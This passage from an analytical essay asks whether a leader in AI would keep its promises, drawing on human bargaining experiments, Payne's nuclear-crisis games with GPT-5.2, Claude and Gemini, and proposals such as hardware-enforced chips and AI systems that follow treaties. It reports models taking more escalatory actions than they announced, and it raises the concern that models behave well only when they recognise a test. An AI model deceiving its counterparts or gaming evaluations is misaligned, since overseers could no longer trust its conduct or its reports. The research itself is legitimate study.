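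### Customers, investors and staff

One such attempt came from a customer, the US Defense Department, which demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic kept this promise, at considerable cost, in the same week that it withdrew its promise to pause. Competition cannot explain why it kept one and withdrew the other, since rivals were ready to take the contract. Anthropic may have cared more about these limits, or it may have expected staff and other customers to care. Outsiders could also see more easily whether it had given in.

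Investors have not punished restraint so far. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the six-week delay, but this is weak evidence because the delay is short and shares move for many reasons. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion in October and had committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. It will need very large revenues to pay for that, and a pause of a year or more would be far harder to afford than one of six weeks. However, a special class of shares lets the founders run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, so shareholders who wanted it to go faster could not easily replace them.

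Employees have more influence because other companies are eager to hire them. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the share sale, and a former employee who resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day trading began. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks later, though nobody outside the company knows whether the departures influenced it.

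Staff do not always use this influence to defend a company's rules. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman, as the rules entitled it to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them owned shares that were about to become very valuable. The board could not run the company without its engineers, and Altman was back within five days.

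A developer whose AI systems did most of the research would depend much less on its staff. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus makes having AI do the research the core of its business plan, and contains a warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

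## Experiments on power and promise-keeping, with people and with AI models

States and companies don't gain leads at random, so researchers can't use their records to separate the effect of power from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. In experiments, researchers can assign power at random. This power is slight and lasts about an hour, but comparing people who received it with people who didn't shows what the power itself changed.

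### Giving leaders more to take

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether power makes people more selfish. They recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once how to pay one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 by taking 60 away. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and took 180 in total from their followers.

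Leaders with one follower and three options took points from their follower about 39% of the time. Adding either two followers or a fourth option raised the figure to about 60%, and adding both raised it to 78%. Followers could not resist or retaliate in any of the groups, so differences in fear of punishment cannot explain the result.

The second study is closer to a test of promise-keeping. Bendahan and colleagues first asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% the more generous option and 3% the selfish one. All the future leaders saw these results. Then 168 leaders made decisions over 15 rounds, earning $59 on average. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth option.

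Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option. Among those who had said so, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. About half of the more powerful leaders took a selfish option in at least half of these rounds, compared with a fifth of the others. Students who scored high for honesty on a personality test behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

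This could be a small example of the type shift problem, in which power changes an actor's aims. But the leaders who gained power also faced a different choice. The selfish option left a single follower with 10 points but left each of three followers with 50, so it may have seemed less cruel to leaders with three. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain.

Most of the change came with that option. The estimated chance that a leader in this group would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when the extra followers arrived, and then to 39% when the extra option was added. Many of these leaders may have had the same values throughout and given in once the temptation was large enough. The result is therefore better evidence that power changes what people do than that it changes what they want, though it is still relevant because an AI leader would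 face a growing temptation too. The students had also only given an opinion about how leaders should behave, and many might have felt more bound by a promise to the particular people they were about to harm.

### Bargaining with someone who is about to get stronger

In Powell's model, a sudden shift in power causes war because the rising side cannot promise to be generous later. Several researchers have turned the model into a game that people play for money.

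Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared the commitment problem with the other standard explanation for war, that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. This supports Powell's view that better information alone would not prevent such wars.

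In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) studied how the length of a relationship affects bargaining. Seventy-two people bargained in pairs over a resource worth a dollar in each period. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept it or fight. Fighting cost each player 20 cents and gave the winner the whole resource from then on. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 70% chance in every later one. After each period, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half of the participants and a 70% chance for the other half.

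In Tingley's game, a longer future should make cooperation harder, though it usually makes it easier, because the weakening player faces a stronger partner for longer. Once players had some experience, they rejected 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was likely to end, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, which players rejected 61% of the time in the long game and 35% in the short one. A rival that expects an AI leader to stay ahead for decades may likewise refuse a generous offer that it would accept from a leader whose advantage was about to fade.

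Proposers in Tingley's game could not make promises about later periods, but those in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) could. The participants, students in Nanjing, played 20 rounds, usually with a new partner in each. Each round had two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. One player was the rising player, whose chance of winning a fight was 20% in the first stage and 70% in the second. The rising player made an offer for the first stage and announced a plan for the second, but could change the plan later. The other player could accept the offer or fight for all 20 tokens, and both players lost 5 tokens if they fought.

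Fighting immediately was worth 11 tokens on average to the weakening player, an 80% chance of 20 tokens minus the cost of 5. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage. If it offered all 10 and later handed over 2 more as promised, the weakening player would end up with 12 and the rising player with 8. In an immediate fight, the rising player would lose 1 token on average. Both therefore gain from a promise of just 2 tokens, if the weakening player can believe it.

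In practice, the weakening players fought in the first stage 57% of the time, and the announced plans made no measurable difference to their decisions. When the weakening players accepted instead, the rising players became the stronger side and then offered an average of only 0.47 tokens out of 10. This average doesn't show how often players broke promises, because some may have announced that they would offer nothing. A player who had already given away the first 10 tokens could also think it fair to keep the second 10.

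Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Version of the game | How often the weakening player fought in the first stage |
|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power (the rising player starts with a 30% chance of winning) | 41.0% |
| Binding plan for the second stage | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of free conversation before each round | 28.9% |
| Same partner and roles for all 20 rounds | 37.4% |
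| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 71.8% |

The last two versions support Powell's conclusion that a more destructive war makes a larger shift in power tolerable. When fighting cost 9 tokens, players almost stopped fighting in the later rounds.

Making the plan binding helped less than one might expect, partly because many rising players promised too little. In 42% of cases, their two offers added up to less than the 11 tokens the weakening player could expect from fighting. About 60% of these low offers led to a fight, compared with 32% of the larger ones. Being able to bind themselves also did not raise the rising players' average earnings. The weakening players gained from it, because some of the binding offers were more generous than necessary.

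Conversation did more to prevent fighting, even though nothing the players said was binding. Many pairs appear to have settled on one of two equal divisions, either all 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 tokens in each. The second division requires the rising player to hand over 5 tokens after becoming the stronger side. Weakening players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 31% of the time after talking, compared with 66% in the original game. These results are the best sign in these experiments that people will trust an unenforceable promise from someone who is gaining power, and that some of that trust is justified.

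Fixed pairs fought less often than strangers did, but the rising players in those pairs still offered almost nothing in the second stage.

Even at their strongest, the rising players did not have a decisive lead, because their partners kept a 30% chance of winning. The partners sometimes fought in the second stage even though they could expect to end up worse off. In the original game they did so in 11% of the rounds that reached that stage, mostly when the rising player had offered less than half of the total. A strong player therefore had some reason to be fair to an angry weaker one, but someone with a decisive lead could ignore that anger.

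### How outsiders react to a broken assurance

Political scientists measure the audience costs of a broken promise with survey experiments, in which they give different groups slightly different versions of an invented story and compare the groups' reactions.

Evidence is mixed on whether voters punish their own leaders for breaking promises. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) found that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. A 2023 replication did not find this penalty, so it may depend on the conflict or on public opinion at the time.

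Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, studied how people in a third country view a state that departs from its commitments. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up by either China or Japan in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Takei then asked how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments.

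Learning of the earlier commitment reduced China's credibility by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents inclined to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's credibility fell by only about 0.16 points, and the share inclined to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Americans were more forgiving of an ally than of a rival. If this holds for AI, a leading state that broke a promise might keep much of its credibility with the countries that benefited from its lead.

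Despite the loss of trust, the information about past commitments made no significant difference to respondents' willingness to work with either government. American allies behaved similarly in 2025.

An earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro bears more directly on whether power excuses a bad record. It varied both China's power and whether China had broken past commitments. A bad record made China's assurances less credible by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and China's power did not significantly change this effect. A stronger state might therefore lose as much trust as a weaker one for the same breach, but need that trust less.

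Respondents to these surveys do not have to act on their opinions. Someone who says that China is no longer credible can keep buying Chinese goods. Like the studies of treaty withdrawal, the surveys therefore cannot show that a damaged reputation would restrain a leader.

### Role-playing a race to advanced AI

Some researchers have tried to make the situation more realistic through role-play. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise about the future of AI, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies. They decide what to research, negotiate with one another and react to crises, while facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 its organisers reported that, across 43 games over four years, players repeatedly negotiated international agreements that proved hard to make robust.

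These games are weak evidence about what a decisive lead would do. The facilitators decide how quickly each team's technology advances and what an advantage allows it to do, so the outcome partly reflects their own views. Players who have read about AI races may act as they think the leader of one would. The games also differ from one another in many ways, so learning how a lead affects an agreement would require playing the same game repeatedly with the lead assigned at random. Each repetition would take a full day of busy professionals' time.

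Role-playing is more useful for finding possibilities that formal models leave out. For example, a team might discover that it can comply with a treaty on training AI models by stealing a rival's model instead. The exercise doesn't show whether real governments would do the same.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Meta's Cicero, the AI system that made negotiation games well known, reached a strong human level in the board game Diplomacy in 2022. Diplomacy players make private deals that nobody can enforce, and betrayal is a normal part of the game. Researchers now use general-purpose language models for such experiments and can read the reasoning the models write before they act.

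In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these options on a scale hidden from the models, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

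Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so about half the time. This measure is narrower than promise-breaking, because an announcement covered only one turn and the rival had given nothing in return. A model that did less than it had announced was bluffing, while one that did more came closer to breaking an assurance of restraint.

By this measure, Claude looked honest when the stakes were low and deceptive when they were high. Its minor actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 60–70% of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. Some of this difference comes from grouping the turns by how severe the action was. The mildest actions can hardly exceed an announcement, and the most severe can hardly fall short of one, so even a model that picked its announcements at random would show some of the same pattern.

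The examples Payne gives suggest, if anything, that the models went back on their word more when they were behind than when they were ahead. In one game Claude announced nuclear posturing, at 175 on the scale, but threatened an all-out nuclear strike, at 850. It explained that its military position was catastrophic and that accepting its losses would invite challenges around the world. In another game, when it was ahead on territory, it decided to consolidate its gains by conventional means and avoid nuclear signals. But these are a few passages from about 780,000 words of reasoning. Payne has published the full results, so other researchers could compare all the turns when a model was ahead with those when it was behind.

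The most dramatic reversal in the study also came under pressure. GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns of a game with a deadline, and Gemini expected it to stay below the nuclear threshold. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. Payne sees this as exploiting a reputation for restraint. Gemini had misjudged its opponent, but the attack did not break an assurance. By Payne's own figures, GPT-5.2 announced an attack at 725 on that turn and chose one at 725, and the simulation's random accidents then turned it into all-out war.

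Deadlines seem to have mattered more than strength. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, even though it had the larger nuclear arsenal. It won six of the eight with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. If it was, a model's good behavior during a long, stable lead would be poor evidence of what it would do when that lead was about to end.

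Some of the reasoning also came from the instructions. In games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued that they had to act before their opportunity passed, which Payne counts as strong support for power transition theory. But in one of these games, Claude cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. The instructions also described one side's leader as unpredictable, so a model that praised unpredictability may have been playing the role it was given. Payne's results are better evidence of these models' ability to reason about credibility and deception than of how they would behave without such instructions.

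The games include no peace settlement that a winner could later keep or break. The models had eight options for concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any. No lead was decisive either. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. A real-world leader whose rivals still had nuclear weapons might make the same mistake.

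Repeated games give some idea of how stable such behavior is. In a 2025 tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from earlier models. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it hurt them. Payne sees strong similarities between those models and their successors in the nuclear crises, which suggests that some habits survive from one generation to the next. But all three models in the 2026 study have newer successors, and a developer can deliberately change a habit through training. The prisoner's dilemma also gives both players the same power, so the tournament is weak evidence of how a leader would behave.

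Language models are also an imperfect guide to how human leaders would behave. In a 2024 comparison that Payne cites, models playing out a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected what the models did. Results from AI models are most useful for predicting what AI systems would do if they held power or advised those who did.

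### An experiment that would isolate a decisive lead

None of these experiments lets two sides make an agreement as equals, gives one of them a decisive lead, and then records whether it keeps its word. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Pairs of players could earn money together and agree how to divide their later earnings. A computer would then assign each pair to one of three groups. In the first, the players would stay equally strong. In the second, one would gain a lead that might later pass to the other. In the third, one would gain a permanent lead, and the other could never retaliate or withhold anything the leader needed.

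The amount a player could gain by breaking the agreement would have to be the same in every group. Otherwise, as in the Swiss experiment, the effect of a larger gain could be mistaken for an effect of power. If players with a permanent lead broke their word more often than players with a temporary one, the likely reason would be that they no longer had to worry about later consequences. If about 60% of players with a permanent lead and 40% of those with a temporary lead broke their word, the experiment would need roughly 100 pairs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 50% and 40%, it would need nearly 400.

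A fourth group could test for the type shift problem. Its leaders would hold power for a while, then return to equal strength before deciding whether to keep the agreement. If they broke their word more often than players who had never held power, holding power would have changed their aims, since both groups would face the same incentives.

Experimenters could just as easily vary doubt about the lead by telling some players that their advantage is certain and others that there is a 20% chance it isn't real. They could also have outsiders watch some of the pairs and later choose whom to deal with, to measure how much reputation restrains a leader that no longer needs its original partner. Players should also be able to propose new terms or let the agreement expire, as real leaders can.

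Larger payments would make the results more convincing, but no laboratory experiment can reproduce what a government would gain or lose through a decisive lead in AI. The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may keep a promise because breaking it would earn them only $20, or break it casually because nobody would be badly hurt. Researchers could run the same game for $10 and for $1,000 to see whether the rate of broken promises changes. If it did, extrapolating from either result to a contest between states would be unsafe.

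Researchers could afford to repeat the same design thousands of times with AI models. But a thousand games with one model are more like a thousand observations of one person than a survey of a thousand people. The experiment would need models from several developers, several wordings of each scenario, and a new round whenever developers released new models. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, as people do when they know they are playing a game. In a more realistic version, researchers would give AI agents real budgets and contracts to manage over several months, and observe what they did when one side's bargaining position improved after signing.

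## Proposals for making promises hold after a decisive lead

No state has yet bound itself in a way that would survive a decisive lead, but several researchers have proposed ways it might be done. Their proposals have no track record, so the best test is to look in each one for the step where a determined leader would escape its commitments.

Patell and Guest consider two ways for the United States to reassure its rivals. It could arrange to face severe consequences if it broke its promise, though it would still be free to break it. Or it could take a step now that makes the forbidden action impossible later, so that nobody has to trust its intentions. They call this a foreclosure guarantee. They consider the most ambitious versions of both approaches speculative and think the US government is very unlikely to accept them today.

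### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. The deposit would restrain an aggressive AI leader only if the leader valued it at least as much as dominance. Returning the deposit would also end the restraint, so a leader that got it back after ten years could then attack without losing it.

To get around this, Patell and Guest suggest that the leader deposit something it can use without taking back. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run its models on them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to recognise an attack quickly, and the rival would have to know how many chips were there and how many the United States had elsewhere.

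A leader could free itself from this constraint by building more chips at home. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and keeps 20 of them abroad as a deposit. If it expands its domestic stock from 80 units to 800, the deposit shrinks from 20% of its computing power to about 2%, a loss it could bear. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or making the deposit out of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government intent on dominance might well accept losing the artefacts.

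The leader could also try to recover its chips by force. But the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at once, which is harder than striking the rival alone. A temporary deposit, in which the chips stayed abroad for several years after American AI reached an agreed level, could also help by giving rivals that time to catch up or negotiate.

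### Weapons that work only in defence

Eric Drexler proposed in 1987 that engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest call these active shields. A leader whose whole arsenal worked this way could defend itself but could not launch a first strike. The electronic locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. However, the state that owns the weapons holds the codes, so the locks restrain its officers but not the state itself.

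Rivals would have to verify that each weapon had the constraint, that nobody could remove it, and that the leader had few weapons without it. They would therefore need access to factories as well as bases. The leader could evade the constraint by secretly building ordinary weapons or converting civilian machines. A large fleet of delivery drones, for example, might need only a software update for military use.

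The weapon must also detect an attack, but its owner has a reason to fake one to unlock it, and an enemy has a reason to hide one to keep it locked. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be harder to cheat, since a missile that shuts down on entering a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location. But such a missile could not be used to retaliate against targets there either, so the leader would need some other deterrent.

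### Automatic penalties

A leader could also build a penalty into its own equipment, an approach called automatic degradation. In Patell and Guest's simplest example, a switch cuts the power to crucial military data centres if sensors detect that the United States has launched a first strike. Automatic degradation could lock the equipment temporarily or destroy it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a legal mechanism known as snapback. The United Nations suspended its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could report a serious breach to the Security Council. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Once a breach was reported, a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, and no other member could veto their return.

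Snapback has a mixed record. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most Council members refused to recognise the attempt. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China declared the move invalid. The penalty was automatic in law, but governments still had to apply it, and Iran was far weaker than the states punishing it.

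A physical switch could work without other governments' cooperation at the moment of the breach, but it would need reliable evidence, because a rival could disarm the leader by faking an attack. Even without sabotage, a 1% chance of a false alarm each year means a 26% chance of at least one over 30 years. An override would reduce that danger, but a leader could use it to cancel a deserved penalty.

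The leader could also train new AI systems or build new data centres without the switch. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. They suggest that building an exempt system could itself trigger the penalty, but this works only if someone detects the construction. If nobody did, the leader could move its forces to the new equipment before attacking and lose only the old equipment, which it would no longer need.

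### AI systems that refuse to help

If a leader's power came from its AI systems, those systems could refuse to help it break its promises. A developer's model specification sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American systems, in line with promises the United States has already made in the United Nations Charter.

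A modest version would let the government change the rule, but only through a public process. It would also require audits and strictly limit who may use a model without the rule. These measures would mainly make a breach more politically damaging. The ambitious version, a foreclosure guarantee, would have every American system refuse to help subjugate another country, no matter who gave the order.

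A rival could trust the ambitious version only if it verified that the systems it knows about still follow the rule and that no secret ones exist. Both are difficult. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing, and ruling out secret systems might require tracking most large computing facilities in the United States. The rule could also miss indirect help. A system that refuses to plan an invasion might still make scientific discoveries that lead to a new weapon, which soldiers could use without AI.

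The succession problem arises here too, because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. Each generation could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the rule. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards. Delaney mentions a similar safeguard as a possible exception, in which the AI would block attempts to create a system without the rule, but adds that the government may not want to bind itself so tightly. Even with this safeguard, human engineers could use an older model to build an unrestricted system, though more slowly.

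Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea from one principle to whole agreements. Their agents would generally obey the state that deployed them but refuse to break a designated treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that agents loyal to a government but indifferent to the law would be less likely than human officials to refuse an illegal order or tell the press about it. Other states could not easily tell whether a breach was deliberate, and would probably assume it was.

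Before acting, a treaty-following agent would write out its reasoning. It would identify the clauses its plan might breach, consider how to interpret them, look up rulings if the text was unclear, and estimate the chance that the plan was illegal. If that chance exceeded an agreed limit, it would refuse and look for another way to reach its goal.

The risk limit could be a loophole. If an agent accepts a 5% risk of a breach at each step, and the risks are independent, a 20-step plan has a 64% chance of at least one breach. A leader could divide a forbidden operation among many agents so that each saw only an acceptable risk. It could also give the work to a department whose agents the treaty did not cover.

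AI models already have some of the necessary legal ability. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law, and judges scored the arguments average to superior. Making models reliable is harder. The assumption that an agent can reflect on legal issues and then decide to refuse is a technical gap, according to *Mind The Gap* (2026). Maas and Olasunkanmi report that models have described the correct method for identifying customary international law and then failed to use it. Models may also behave well only when they recognise a test. Outsiders would also need to know that the agents a government deployed had the same instructions as the ones they had inspected.

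Treaties also change. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers can train a model never to make biological weapons and leave that rule alone, whereas a rule to follow current agreements must be updated without letting anyone tamper with it. An agent that followed a treaty faithfully would also follow its withdrawal clause, so once its government had lawfully left, the agent would have no reason to refuse orders the treaty had prohibited.

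### Chips that enforce an agreement

Software is easy to copy and alter, so some researchers want to build the guarantee into AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie describe chips that each have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing, or block computations that break a rule, such as training a very large model that has not passed agreed safety tests.

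In the strict version, the chips accept new rules only if every state in a small group of major states has signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and a majority can renew it if the states cannot agree on changes. A government could then not free its own chips from the rules by announcing that it had left the agreement.

Rival states would have to trust the hardware. Two blocs could each supply a processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every thousand chips, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000, but less than a 10% chance with a batch of 100. A hundred chips are too few to train a leading model, but a thief might need only one to smuggle a finished model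 out of the system.

A leader could escape its commitments by making ordinary chips. At present this would take time, giving rivals some warning, because no country has the whole supply chain for advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately keeping it divided. But a leader with a decisive advantage in AI might be able to design and run new factories much faster than anyone can today.

One state might also find a flaw that frees its own chips from the restrictions and then refuse to sign any rule change, leaving everyone else bound. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make the strict version unacceptable to major states. They think a looser version, in which chips prove compliance but do not enforce it, would probably be more stable because the other side could respond to a breach at once. The looser version would fail if a breach could win a decisive advantage within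 hours, which they thought implausible in 2025.

Most of this hardware does not exist. Some chips already have security features that engineers could adapt, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the full technology may take several years to develop. Chips may never be able to enforce some rules. For example, a processor can count calculations, but it can hardly detect whether the drone it controls is carrying parcels or bombs.

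### Preventing a decisive lead by threatening sabotage

All these designs try to restrain a leader that already has an overwhelming advantage. Aarne and Petrie compare this approach with preserving a balance of power, so that no state gets that far ahead. They expect leading states to prefer a promise to respect sovereignty, since it lets them keep most of the benefits of their lead. Weaker states have reason to prefer a balance, because if they accept only a ban on the weapons they can foresee, they may be hopelessly behind by the time someone invents a new weapon.

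Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if one state seemed close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project to preserve the balance of power. They might start by spying and secretly degrading its training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb them as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the great powers. A leader could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but construction would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

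This approach does not depend on anyone's good faith. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

Critics object that sabotage could start a war, especially because nobody knows how much AI progress would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence risks war, and that agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation would reduce that risk. They add that threats can work without an exact limit. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

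They do propose one limit, fully automated AI research. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell when a developer had reached it. Even evaluators who had seen Anthropic's unredacted risk report could not be sure whether the company had passed its own threshold for automated research by July 2026, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that deterrence works only if there is a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Some critics fear that automated research could produce superintelligence within weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most projections.

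Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the balance also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage. Training now needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a project easy to find and damage. If projects became hard to find or damage, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter.

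Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then resort to sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. This is one analyst's judgment, but it is far less confident than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat deterrence as the default. Even if they are right, the threat of sabotage protects rivals only while they can still carry it out, so it would no longer restrain a project that had evaded sabotage.

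### Sharing the technology

States could preserve a balance more peacefully by limiting the computing power that each may use. Aarne and Petrie consider this relatively feasible, but better algorithms would keep making the same chips more productive, and a state with more chips could use the surplus for AI research. Governments could also share their best models, or let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI hardware. The ability to do so would give a lagging state something to bargain with.

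The most complete form of sharing is a joint international project, which its supporters often compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory. If all the leading work happened there, no member would have a private lead. But governments would have to give up their own projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a national project. The host country might also be tempted to seize the laboratory.

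Aarne and Petrie reply that a joint project could grow out of smaller steps, such as sharing models. Secure chips could help show that no member was running a secret project. Each member could also keep a working copy of every finished model on its own protected chips, and the others could not take it back. If the host seized the laboratory, it would gain a head start on the next model, but its partners would still have the latest finished one.

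### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Any of these arrangements would be easier to negotiate while the outcome of the race is still uncertain, because a state that might lose has a reason to accept rules that protect the loser.

Aarne and Petrie model the choice between keeping an agreement and racing. In a simplified version, the present balance is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If there is no risk of catastrophe, a state with a 75% chance of winning by breaking the agreement first can expect 1.125 from racing, so it races. A risk of catastrophe above 11% is enough to stop it. If the state were certain to win, the risk would have to be above 33%.

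On the same numbers, an agreement may be easier to reach early in a race. A state that sees no danger of catastrophe will prefer the agreement only if it puts its chance of winning below two thirds. Both sides may be below that level at first. If each later becomes convinced that it has a 70% chance of winning, which cannot be true of both, neither will sign.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. If they are right and governments are rational, a treaty against building superintelligence would need little enforcement. But a government that expects to win the race safely is not in a trust dilemma, and its rivals cannot easily tell what it believes.

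It is not too late for an agreement, even though the United States is ahead. Its lead of seven months, the figure Finke uses, is far from decisive, and China still has economic and military leverage. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may want to use such leverage early, while they still have it. Signing a treaty early would not be enough, because a treaty that relies on reputation gets weaker as the leader pulls away. The lagging states would have to insist that inspections, secure chips or shared models be in place before their leverage is gone.

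### The price of a promise that nobody can break

A commitment strong enough to bind a decisive leader would still bind it if the commitment turned out to be a mistake. Developers correct dangerous AI systems by changing their goals, and a system that ensured its successors always kept a certain rule would resist that correction. Patell and Guest warn that the technique for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in a badly chosen or malicious principle.

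A government that can make binding promises can also face demands to make them. Today, a government can refuse to make a permanent promise by pointing out that nobody would believe it. If it could bind itself permanently, a rival could threaten war unless it did, and might demand much more than respect for the rival's own sovereignty. Patell and Guest therefore want researchers to focus on mechanisms that suit reasonable demands and would be of little use for unreasonable ones.

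Shared control has a similar drawback. If every major state must approve a change to the rules on AI chips, no single government can rewrite them for its own benefit. But any one of them can also block an urgent correction, and the state most willing to take risks decides how strict new rules can be. Aarne and Petrie would limit the damage by always allowing small computing clusters to run freely and permanently approving some models known to be safe.

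Finke's proposed agreement to limit AI training would run for a fixed period, after which a new international body would set the conditions for relaxing it. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, and members should be able to respond if an outsider began to catch up. But a member that was pulling ahead could also leave this way, and four months' warning would be of little help to rivals that had no means of catching up or stopping it.
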